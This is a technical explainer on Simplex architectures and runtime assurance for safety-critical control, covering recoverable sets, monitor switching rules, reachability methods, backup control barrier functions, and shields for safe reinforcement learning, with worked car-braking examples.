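# Simplex Architectures and Backup Controllers: Can the Fallback Always Take Over in Time?

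## What a Simplex architecture is and what it promises

A Simplex architecture lets a controller that is too complicated to verify run a system most of the time. It adds a simpler, verified controller and a monitor that switches to the simpler controller while it can still keep the system safe. The design comes from industrial control in the 1990s. Fighter aircraft now use a version of it, and researchers have tried it on road vehicles and spacecraft and, more recently, used it to safeguard neural networks.

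*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a case in which this kind of architecture saved a life. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, told the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on the jets since autumn 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

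Auto GCAS has the same parts as any Simplex design. The plant is the physical or software system under control, here the aircraft. The complex controller, here the pilot, is capable but unverified and normally runs the plant. The fallback controller is simpler and takes over when danger threatens. On the F-16 it flies a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. The monitor watches the plant and decides when the fallback controller must take over. On the F-16 it keeps projecting the path the recovery manoeuvre would follow, and it starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain.

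Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. It keeps a system safe by checking and overriding its controller during operation, rather than by proving the controller correct beforehand. Some authors call the complex controller the advanced, primary or performance controller. The fallback may be called the safety, baseline or backup controller, and the monitor is often called the decision module.

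### From factory upgrades to a general principle

The Simplex architecture began as an answer to a maintenance problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories where people were afraid to change working software. In one of its anecdotes, a research department had raised a product's yield on a pilot plant, and the full-scale plant needed only simple changes to its control logic to do the same. The line manager blocked the changes because the technician who wrote the code had left and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the whole process.

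The standard defence against failure, running copies of the same software on several computers and using the majority's output, did not help with upgrades. If operators upgraded a minority of the copies, the new version was always outvoted, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version made the system fail. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox, and they escaped it by no longer requiring redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a cabin pressure system both keep passengers alive. They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. By their account, the audience could improve the control but could not make it worse.

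The design was still meant for replacing controllers safely when Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied it to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2001) made the wider claim in *Using simplicity to control complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Sha's proposal as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

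Sha illustrates the idea with list sorting in a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items through a small verified component, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any of them. When the fast program finishes, a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that a human could take the fast program's place.

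A program can check a sorted list before anyone uses it, but there may be no way to determine whether a command to an aircraft's control surfaces is correct. Sha's test is whether the simple controller could still keep the plant stable from the state the command would leave it in. If it could, the command may go ahead, even if it is incorrect. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller derives from control laws that had flown on the 747 for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

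Engineers want a Simplex architecture because it reduces what they have to prove. In commercial aviation, they must show that an aircraft meets strict safety constraints under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues note that neural networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees, and Sha points out that some unverifiable components are people, such as a surgical patient who presses a button for more of a potentially lethal painkiller. In a Simplex design, engineers prove properties of the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller instead of the complex controller. The proof gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes.

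Researchers have applied the design to machine learning for the same reason. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition and built Simplex systems around them for a laboratory pendulum and a small rover. In both, the fallback contained the network's unsafe behaviour, though these were small machines in test conditions. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general models behind systems such as chatbots. They argue that formal verification scales badly to such models, so they rely on a Simplex architecture to keep the system safe while it runs. However, Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers still need some confidence in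 the complex controller, and that runtime assurance should add to it.

### Obeying the rule now and being able to go on obeying it

Stating what a Simplex architecture guarantees requires a few sets of states. A state is a list of the quantities needed to predict what the plant does next. For a car driving straight at a wall, these are the distance d to the wall and the speed v.

The constraint set consists of all states that do not currently violate the safety rule. If the rule is "do not hit the wall", the set includes every state in which the car has not reached the wall, whatever its speed. Hobbs and colleagues give the extreme example of a car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which is in the constraint set even though no driver could keep it from hitting the wall.

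A numerical example shows the same gap. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 6 m/s², that is 400/12, or 33.3 m, and the stop takes 3.3 seconds. If the driver brakes 40 m from the wall, the car stops 6.7 m short of it. If the driver waits until 30 m, the car has still broken no rule when braking begins, but it hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

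So the monitor must switch to the backup controller before the plant reaches the edge of the constraint set. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article, Foo compares waiting until the edge to stopping a car just before it hits the wall. The monitor needs a smaller set, which designers build by working backwards from states where the plant can stay.

That place is the terminal set, a set of states in which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. For the car, it contains the states in which the car is stopped short of the wall with the brake on. Many plants cannot stop. For vehicles like these, Hobbs and colleagues mention terminal sets such as circling paths for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft.

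The recoverable set then consists of the states from which a given fallback controller reaches the terminal set without leaving the constraint set. If the car's fallback is full braking, the recoverable set contains every state with d ≥ v²/12, where d is in metres and v is in metres per second. At 20 m/s, the car needs a distance of at least 33.3 m. The formula also gives a maximum speed for each distance, which is about 19 m/s at 30 m.

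The recoverable set is useful because it is forward invariant under the fallback. A set is forward invariant under a controller if a plant that starts inside the set stays inside it for as long as that controller runs. The constraint set is not forward invariant under full braking, as the car at 30 m shows. The terminal set is forward invariant under the fallback by definition, and the recoverable set is too. If the fallback has a safe path from the present state to the terminal set, then after the plant has followed that path for a moment, the rest of the path is still safe and still leads to the terminal set, so the new state is also recoverable.

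A recoverable set belongs to one particular fallback. If the fallback brakes gently at 3 m/s² instead of using full braking, the car at 20 m/s needs 66.7 m to stop. At 50 m it is then outside the gentle fallback's recoverable set, although harder braking would still save it. The viability kernel is the largest part of the constraint set that some permissible controller can make forward invariant. Outside it, no permissible control can prevent an eventual violation. For a car that can only speed up and slow down, full braking recovers every state in the kernel, so its recoverable set is the kernel. In more complicated plants, the set that engineers can compute by stability theory, reachability analysis or simulation may be much smaller than the kernel, in which case the monitor takes control away from the complex controller earlier than is physically necessary.

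### The safety argument

The guarantee follows from a short induction, which Hobbs and colleagues present for a plant that moves in discrete steps. Let x be the present state, u a command, F(x, u) the next state, and R the recoverable set.

At every step the complex controller proposes a command u. The monitor computes F(x, u), the state that command would lead to. If F(x, u) lies in R, the command goes to the plant unchanged. Otherwise the plant receives the fallback's command.

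Suppose the plant is in R at some step. If the monitor lets the proposed command through, the next state is in R because the monitor has checked that it will be. If the fallback acts instead, the next state is in R because R is forward invariant under the fallback. By induction, a plant that starts in R never leaves it, and since R lies inside the constraint set, the plant never violates the safety rule.

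Suppose the car's monitor acts every tenth of a second, in which the car covers 2 m at 20 m/s, and the complex controller always proposes holding that speed. At 36 m from the wall, the proposed command would bring the car to 34 m, which is more than the 33.3 m it needs to stop, so the monitor allows it. At 34 m, the command would bring the car to 32 m, so the monitor rejects it and the car brakes, stopping 0.7 m short of the wall. The monitor has to check whether the next state is recoverable. If it checked only the present state, it would approve the command at 34 m, and the car would brake from 32 m and hit the wall at 4 m/s.

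The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so the conclusion holds whether that controller is a neural network, a student pilot or a program full of bugs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the plant achieves anything, since a car parked in front of the wall satisfies it.

### Six assumptions

Since the reasoning is sound, an accident in a Simplex system must come from a failed premise. Foo lists three requirements that Sha placed on the switch: the system can take control from the faulty controller before the plant leaves the admissible states, the fallback can control the plant after the switch, and the plant then stays within the admissible states and settles. Sha's position paper names properties that engineers must verify under a stated fault model, including that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple parts and that the simple parts run on time. Written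 out in full, the induction uses six assumptions.

1. The start is recoverable. If somebody switches the system on when the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the monitor will correctly reject every proposal, the fallback will brake, and the car will crash. A disturbance that throws the plant out of the recoverable set in the middle of a run has the same effect. Hobbs and colleagues therefore suggest that the monitor work with a smaller set than the true one, chosen so that the fallback draws the plant back into it from the buffer around it.

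2. The state is known. The monitor predicts the next state from the present one, so it needs good measurements and a good model. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi assumed outright that the plant's states are observable. In the braking example, an error of one metre in the measured distance is enough to use up the 0.7 m that remained. Crenshaw met the problem in a laboratory where model cars sometimes collided. A Simplex redesign of the camera system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time and stopped any car whose location was doubtful. Stopping the doubtful cars matters more than the 99%, because the induction has no room for even one wrong position in a hundred that passes as right.

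3. The switch comes in time. On paper the monitor checks and the fallback acts within a single step. Sha and colleagues proved a limit on the real delay for one arrangement, in which three computers watch one another: once a violation by the computer in charge is detectable, that computer loses control within twice the longest sampling period in the group. Such limits are far from routine. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, complain that existing methods for designing fallback controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

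4. The switch takes effect. The fallback's commands must reach the actuators and the complex controller's commands must stop reaching them. The 1995 design handled this by letting a trusted safety unit carry all of a subsystem's communication with the rest of the application, possibly including its traffic with the devices. It could also give that unit a higher priority on the processor, so that a runaway program could not starve it of computing time. Nesti and colleagues separate the two sides more strictly, with a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs isolated operating systems on one computer. The neural network runs on one side, while sensing, actuation, the monitor and the fallback stay on the other.

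5. The fallback works from the state that it inherits. Engineers verify a fallback against a model of the plant, and the plant can change. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that the original design copes with software failures but may not function once a physical failure has altered the plant's dynamics. If a wet road or a worn brake cuts the car's braking from 6 to 3 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 66.7 m, and a monitor that still uses 33.3 m will switch far too late.

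6. The end state stays safe. The induction covers all future time only because the terminal set is forward invariant, and it is forward invariant only with respect to the dangers that the designers wrote into the rule. The stationary car is safe from the wall. The model contains no traffic behind it. Hobbs and colleagues show what a more careful definition looks like for a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another: they count fuel as part of the state, make running out of it a violation, and choose as one terminal set the orbits that the spacecraft can follow without firing its thrusters.

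## Working out when the fallback can still succeed

For the car and the wall, the recoverable set is every state in which the distance is at least v²/12. Few plants have such a formula. A realistic model of an F-16 can have 16 state variables, and engineers have no equation for the states from which its fallback succeeds. They compute an approximation instead, which may leave out some recoverable states but must not include any from which the fallback fails.

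Before the plant runs, some methods compute the set of states from which the fallback can succeed, so the monitor only has to look up whether the next state is in the set. Others instead test many times a minute, as the plant runs, whether the fallback would succeed from the next state.

### Sets that engineers compute in advance

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, name two usual ways to design the switching rule: control theory with linear matrix inequalities, and reachability analysis. The first uses a Lyapunov function, a number V calculated from the state that falls for as long as a given controller runs, as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. If V falls under the fallback, a plant that starts in the region V ≤ c stays there, so the region is forward invariant. If the region also fits inside the constraint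 set, every state in it is recoverable.

Suppose a trolley must stay within 1 m of a mark. Let x be its distance from the mark in metres and v its speed, and let the fallback set the acceleration to −x − 2v. For this fallback, V = 3x² + 2xv + v² is a Lyapunov function, because it falls at the rate 2x² + 2v². The largest region of this shape that stays within the 1 m limit is V ≤ 2.

The region V ≤ 2 is safe but too small. If the trolley stands still 0.9 m from the mark, V is 2.43, so the monitor takes over, even though the fallback would bring the trolley straight back. The motor also limits the region, because the fallback may command up to 3 m/s² inside V ≤ 2. If the motor can deliver only 1.5 m/s², the simplest remedy is to shrink the region to V ≤ 0.5, which reaches only 0.5 m from the mark.

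For a linear plant, engineers can compute V with standard optimisation software. They write V = xᵀPx, where x is now the whole list of state variables and P is an unknown matrix. V falls while the fallback is in charge if AᵀP + PA is negative definite, where A describes how the plant moves under the fallback. This condition is linear in the entries of P, so it is a linear matrix inequality, which the software handles well. The software can search for the largest region that respects the limits and choose the fallback's settings at the same time. The monitor then needs only a few multiplications per check. However, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that this method needs linear dynamics and linear constraints. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, computers that control physical machinery.) For nonlinear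 plants, they see no direct way to create a trusted fallback and monitor.

Backward reachability also works for nonlinear plants. The computation starts from the terminal set, and each round adds every state in the constraint set from which the fallback takes one step to enter the set built so far. With steps of a tenth of a second, the car braking from 20 m/s needs 34 rounds. If the computation tries every permissible command at each state, and not only the fallback's, it finds the states that some controller could save and also produces a fallback controller. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) defines the backward reachable set in this broader sense.

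The state space is often too large for an exact computation. The standard exact technique, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, usually works on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a plant with four variables needs 10⁸ points and one with 16 variables needs 10³². Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, say that reachability analysis takes too much computation to run in real time for high-dimensional nonlinear systems. They use it on a four-variable example to compute the true viability kernel, against which they compare methods that need less computation.

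### Recomputing the boundary while the plant runs

A monitor with an onboard computer can check one state at a time by computing forwards from it, without having the whole set. Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha presented such a method for Simplex at a conference in 2014, and the fuller *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combines the offline methods with a reachability computation that runs during operation. The plant can then be outside a precomputed region such as V ≤ 2 at the switch, as long as the fallback would provably bring it inside without breaking a constraint on the way.

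For an inverted pendulum whose motor could saturate, the verified region was more than twice as large as with the earlier approach, so the complex controller could keep running more often. The computation also ran on ARM processors and on Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which are small chips for embedded devices.

Musau and colleagues adapted the algorithm to the F1/10, an autonomous racing car at one-tenth scale. The car's controller issued a command every 50 ms, and the monitor had 25 ms of that period for its check. The monitor computed boxes enclosing every position the car could reach within 1.0 s if it held the proposed command, given the uncertainty in the model. It did the same for the other cars on the track, assuming they kept their speed and direction. If the car's boxes overlapped an obstacle, a track wall or another car's boxes, the fallback took over.

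The boxes always enclose more than the car can reach, so an overlap may be a false alarm. The algorithm therefore starts with ten boxes, then tightens them by halving the time step and repeating, as long as it estimates that the next round will finish in the remaining time.

This rule checks whether the complex controller's command would cause a collision within one second, not whether the fallback can still succeed. Musau and colleagues chose one second based on how long the car took to stop at speeds below 1.5 m/s, and they use this horizon in place of a proof that the fallback can succeed. They did not verify the fallback, which is a cautious version of a controller that steers towards the widest gap. They say that the reachability algorithm has provable guarantees but the whole architecture does not.

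The simulations show the effect of that omission. Musau and colleagues ran each configuration for five one-minute races, with one of three complex controllers in charge. The first, which followed a fixed path around the track, collided in 40 to 100% of runs in every configuration with obstacles when it drove without Simplex, and never collided with Simplex. Simplex also helped a neural network trained to imitate the path follower, but with two cars on the track, obstacles and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the network still crashed in 80% of runs, compared with 100% without Simplex. The gap-following controller did worse with Simplex in one configuration. At 0.5 m/s with two cars, it never crashed on its own but crashed in every run with Simplex. Musau and colleagues describe the overall effect for the neural network and the gap follower as a meaningful decrease in collisions, which does not fit that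 configuration. They later eliminated all collisions by lengthening the horizon, but the fallback then drove much more of the time.

The check usually finished within its 25 ms deadline. On the car's own computer, a Jetson TX2, it took about 10 ms on average and missed the deadline at most 0.03% of the time. The longest check in each trial averaged 24 ms at 0.5 m/s and 32 ms at 1.0 m/s. On a laptop, nearly 3% of checks missed the deadline. The software ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee timing, so the longest observed times are not proven worst cases.

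Uncertainty was the larger problem, because it made the monitor hand control to the fallback more often. With the car's exact position and no allowance for error in its parameters, the neural network kept control 80% of the time. When the monitor allowed for 45% error, the total area of the boxes grew sixteenfold and the network's share fell to 38%. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the share fell to under 2%.

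### Always holding a checked plan

Both kinds of computation described so far require a trusted fallback controller. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues removes that requirement: neither controller needs verification, because the monitor accepts only plans that it has checked.

The monitor always stores a plan (a sequence of commands) that is permanently safe from the present state. This means that if the plant carries out the whole plan and then repeats the last command forever, it stays within its constraints under any disturbance the model allows. At each step the complex controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller builds a plan that begins with it. The monitor tests this plan and stores it in place of the old one if it proves permanently safe. If the plan fails the test, or the test takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan. The plant then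 carries out the first command of whichever plan the monitor holds.

When the car is 36 m from the wall, its stored plan might be to hold 20 m/s for a tenth of a second, then brake at 6 m/s² and stay stopped. At 34 m, a new plan that also starts by holding 20 m/s for a tenth of a second fails the test, so the car carries out the rest of the stored plan and brakes.

Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The safety theorem shows that the system is safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof uses the same induction as for a plain Simplex design, with the stored plan in place of the recoverable set. The induction works because what remains of a permanently safe plan after one step is still permanently safe.

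A monitor could satisfy that theorem by rejecting every plan, so the transparency theorem gives three conditions under which the complex controller's commands always reach the plant. Every command from the complex controller must leave the plant in a state from which some permanently safe plan exists. The fallback controller must find a permanently safe plan that begins with the proposed command whenever there is one, and the monitor must accept every such plan. No real fallback planner always finds such a plan, but the theorem shows that needless interventions occur because either the planner missed a safe plan or the monitor failed to recognise one.

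The main test used simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced on a circle and flew towards the opposite side, so that they would all meet in the middle. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks that compress the lookup table, hundreds of gigabytes in size, of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises one aircraft about one intruder, so Mehmood and colleagues had each aircraft run it against every other aircraft and follow the advice about the closest one. Nobody had proved this method safe. The first stored plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever. The monitor accepted a new plan if no aircraft left the limits of the model, they all stayed at least 1,500 ft apart, and the plan ended with the aircraft nearly level and moving away from one another for several seconds.

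With three aircraft controlled by the neural networks alone, two passed within 175 ft of each other, well inside the 500 ft that defines a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, the closest approach was 1,602 ft. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but under the networks alone the aircraft took long detours and stayed 5,342 ft apart, while under Black-Box Simplex they passed at 1,600 ft on nearly straight paths. With 15 aircraft, a system of 240 state variables, the closest approach was 1,500.5 ft, and the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

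Simulation speed and model uncertainty limit this result. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a computer simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, so a working system would need parallel or faster code. If a check doesn't finish in time, the monitor falls back on the stored plan. This does not endanger the aircraft, but it takes control away from the complex controller. Testing a plan by simulation is also valid only if the plant behaves exactly as the model predicts. For seven simple robots, Mehmood and colleagues could account for sensor errors and disturbances by computing reachable sets, which took about 2 ms. They regard that computation as intractable for large nonlinear systems such as the 15 aircraft. Errors also accumulate, because a fixed list of commands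 does not correct for drift as a controller would.

### Letting the complex controller run on towards a later switch

Black-Box Simplex checks whether the complex controller may act for one more step. Model predictive shielding, a method from safe reinforcement learning, makes the same check with a fixed fallback controller. Both can interrupt a safe manoeuvre. Suppose a car's fallback is to pull over to the hard shoulder, and a lorry is driving alongside. Pulling over now would cause a crash, but the road ahead is clear and the lorry will have passed in three seconds. A monitor that tests only an immediate switch finds no valid plan and stops the complex controller when it is safer than the fallback.

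The gatekeeper algorithm searches for the latest moment when the fallback can still take over safely. It uses a model of the plant, both controllers, a constraint set and a terminal set. The monitor simulates the complex controller for a time T, then the fallback for a fixed period. The simulated path is valid if it never leaves the constraint set and ends in the terminal set. The monitor tries the longest T first, then shorter ones until it finds a valid path. If it finds one with T above zero, the complex controller stays in control. Otherwise the fallback takes over. Between searches, the monitor counts down the approved time T.

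In the lorry example, the fallback cannot succeed during the next three seconds, so there is no valid escape if the complex controller crashes or behaves differently from the simulation in that time. The induction for a plain Simplex design holds whatever the complex controller does. If a gatekeeper approves a path through such a stretch, its guarantee depends on either the complex controller following the predicted path or the monitor replaying the simulated commands itself.

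### Correcting the command gradually

With backup control barrier functions, the monitor simulates the fallback, which may never actually run, and uses the simulation to limit the complex controller's current command.

A control barrier function uses a function h(x) that is zero or more when the state x satisfies the safety rule, such as the car's distance from the wall. The command must keep the rate of change of h at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The plant may approach the edge more and more slowly but may not cross it. If h is only the distance from the wall, this condition can become impossible for a plant with limited brakes to meet, because h does not account for speed.

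The backup version applies the condition to the fallback's future. Let φ(τ, x) be the state that the plant would reach after τ seconds if the fallback took over at x, let T be the length of the rollout, and let h_b be a function that is zero or more inside the terminal set. The present command must then satisfy two conditions:

- Along the rollout, for every τ from 0 to T, the rate of change of h(φ(τ, x)) is at least −α(h(φ(τ, x))).
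- At its end, the rate of change of h_b(φ(T, x)) is at least −α_b(h_b(φ(T, x))), where α_b is a function of the same kind as α.

The rates here describe how fast the predicted states change as the plant moves under the present command. Together, the two conditions keep the plant in the set from which the fallback stays safe for T seconds and finishes in the terminal set. Both are linear in the command, so solving a small quadratic program gives the permitted command closest to the one the complex controller proposed. The monitor checks the first condition only at a finite number of points along the rollout, so engineers must place them closely enough to rule out a violation between them.

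If the car brakes fully from 20 m/s when it is 50 m from the wall, it stops 16.7 m short. With α(h) = h per second, the condition lets this margin shrink by at most 16.7 m/s. Holding a constant speed would shrink it by 20 m/s, so the car must brake at about 1 m/s². At 80 m the condition imposes no restriction, and when the margin reaches zero the car must brake at the full 6 m/s². An ordinary Simplex monitor would not intervene until 34 m, and would then brake as hard as possible.

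### How early each method intervenes

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues compared the three rollout methods by the set of states in which each leaves the complex controller's command unchanged. They prove that the gatekeeper leaves it unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does, because the options it searches include switching to the fallback after one step. They also prove that if a backup barrier function leaves the command unchanged at a state and at all nearby states in its safe set, the gatekeeper does too at that state. The complex controller can then run unaltered for a short time without leaving the states from which the fallback works, which is all the gatekeeper needs for a valid path.

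They blame the extra interventions on the way the barrier function and model predictive shielding both judge safety, which is by whether the fallback's manoeuvre is feasible and not by whether the complex controller could safely continue. Two simulations illustrate this. In the first, a robot must travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback retreats into a side pocket. Under the barrier function and model predictive shielding, the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal. Under the gatekeeper, it hid there once and then went through. In the second, a car drives along a clear motorway lane, and its fallback is to cross a lane with another vehicle in it to reach an empty lane. Only the gatekeeper let the car keep driving straight.

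| Method | Hallway: complex controller's share of steps | Hallway: mean computing time | Motorway: complex controller's share of steps | Motorway: mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| Gatekeeper, simulations in parallel | 87.5% | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

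The average run times all fit within the monitor's decision period, which was 100 ms in the hallway and 50 ms on the motorway. However, a monitor that must decide in every period needs its slowest run to fit too. The percentages come from five randomised trials per scenario, in situations where waiting helps, and one of the reviewers, Panagou, also helped to invent the gatekeeper. The inclusion theorems hold whatever the scenario, but they don't show how often the difference matters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a short search horizon or a coarse set of switching times makes the gatekeeper behave almost like model predictive shielding.

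### Making the recoverable set larger

A better search cannot make up for a weak fallback, but having several fallbacks can help. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, with an empty lane beside it. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 33.3 m. Moving 3 m sideways, with the same 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration and then deceleration, takes 1.4 seconds and 28.3 m. From 30 m away, braking fails and swerving works. At 10 m/s, braking takes only 8.3 m and swerving takes 14.1 m. A monitor that simulates both fallbacks and accepts a command if either succeeds can use every state from which at least one of them could recover. This requires one more rollout per candidate in each control period, although the monitor can run the rollouts in parallel. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) cites earlier work that combines several fallback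 controllers in this way.

Another remedy is to enlarge the terminal set, so that each rollout reaches it sooner. Chun and colleagues do this offline, for plants whose equations are polynomials or have good polynomial approximations. They use the fact that a polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. Checking for this form is a tractable optimisation problem, while checking directly that a polynomial is never negative is very hard in general.

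Chun and colleagues begin with a small terminal set and its fallback. The software then looks for a new controller and a function V that falls over time under it. It makes the region V ≤ γ at the start of the horizon as large as possible, while requiring that the region contain the old terminal set, that trajectories from it respect the safety rule and the actuator limits, and that they reach the old terminal set by the end of the horizon. An ordinary backward reachable set need not be forward invariant, since a trajectory could leave it before reaching the old terminal set. Chun and colleagues therefore also require the region at every later time to lie inside the region at the start. They prove that the larger region is then a valid terminal set, provided that the new controller acts outside the old set and the old fallback acts inside it.

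In simulations, the set grew noticeably. When a controller kept pushing a point mass towards a boundary, the monitor intervened later than before. For a simplified quadcopter with four state variables, the complex controller kept control only slightly longer. The search can stop at a local optimum, and plants with more variables remain future work.

Uzun and Daş enlarge the terminal set during operation. When a rollout succeeds, the monitor stores a chain of overlapping balls along the rollout's path. Each ball must lie in the constraint set, and the fallback must carry every state in it to the next ball without leaving the stored region. The last ball must lie in the terminal set or in a ball that the monitor stored earlier. Uzun and Daş prove that the union of the terminal set and all the stored balls is forward invariant under the fallback, and that the plant reaches the original terminal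 set from any of the balls in finite time.

Suppose the car's monitor can simulate only two seconds ahead. Braking at 6 m/s², the car loses 12 m/s in that time, so the monitor can certify a full stop only from 12 m/s or less. Once it has stored those states, it can also certify 20 m/s, because a two-second rollout from that speed ends at 8 m/s, inside the stored region. In simulation, a quadrotor using this approach completed its task with a shorter prediction horizon than an ordinary backup barrier function needed.

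### What the calculations take for granted

All these methods start from states where the plant can safely remain. Kim and colleagues assume a known terminal set; Chun and colleagues, like Uzun and Daş, enlarge one they already have; and Black-Box Simplex needs a final command that the plant can safely repeat forever. Such a command is easy to find for a robot that can stop, but for aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues had to rely on a geometric argument about diverging flight paths.

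The methods also need a model whose errors have a known limit, because the prediction error grows with the length of the rollout. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for plants with unknown parameters, such as mass or damping. If the model's rate of change is off by at most d, and L measures how quickly nearby paths can separate, the predicted state is off by at most d(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L after τ seconds. With L = 1 per second, the bound is 1.7d after one second and 19d after three. After 12 seconds, the length of the fallback rollout in the hallway simulation, it exceeds 160,000d. This is a worst case, and the actual error is much smaller when the fallback pulls neighbouring paths together, but the growth explains why a longer rollout does not always give the monitor more room. Daş and colleagues tighten the barrier conditions by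 this bound, then loosen them as data from the plant narrows down the parameters. They still need a known range for every parameter at the start. The delay before the fallback's command takes effect requires a further margin.

Finally, the fallback needs enough control authority. Daş and colleagues assume a fallback that can keep the system in its terminal set for every parameter value in the known range. For the car, the monitor therefore has to use the weakest braking in the range, and the guarantee does not hold on a road where braking is even weaker.

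## Backup policies in safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards that measure how well it is doing. Its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, starts out poor and improves with experience, so the agent is most likely to act dangerously early in training. Researchers therefore use a Simplex arrangement in which the learned policy is the complex controller, a backup policy is the fallback, and a shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The methods in the previous section require engineers to already have a fallback, a terminal set and a model with limited error. A learning agent may start without some of these, and shielding methods differ mainly in which ones the designers must supply before training.

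### Shields as safety games

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the whole shield before training. The designers write a safety rule in a logic that can describe sequences of events. They also write an abstraction, which is a finite model of everything the environment might do.

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and it flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each switch. The agent has to learn to heat the water with little energy, without knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

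The rule and the abstraction define a game. In each turn the environment picks the next observation and the system picks the next action, and the system wins if play never breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can always win. To compute it, a program starts with every state that does not break the rule. It then deletes each state from which the environment could force play out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The tank's game has 602 states, and the computation takes less than a second.

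During training, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region. For the tank, it blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening it commits the system to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, so from 94 litres the level could reach 100, which is not allowed. Similarly, an open valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it commits the system to losing up to 3 litres.

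Within the model, a safe action always exists because the program has deleted every state without one. The winning region is also less restrictive than the recoverable set of a single fallback, since the agent may take any action that keeps it inside the region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in that it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

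No shield can guarantee safety if the initial state lies outside the winning region. The guarantee also fails if the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out. For example, if the tank springs a leak and loses 2 litres per second, the shield still lets the agent close the valve at 4 litres, and the tank runs dry two seconds later. The game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system, so the shield is not required to respond to it.

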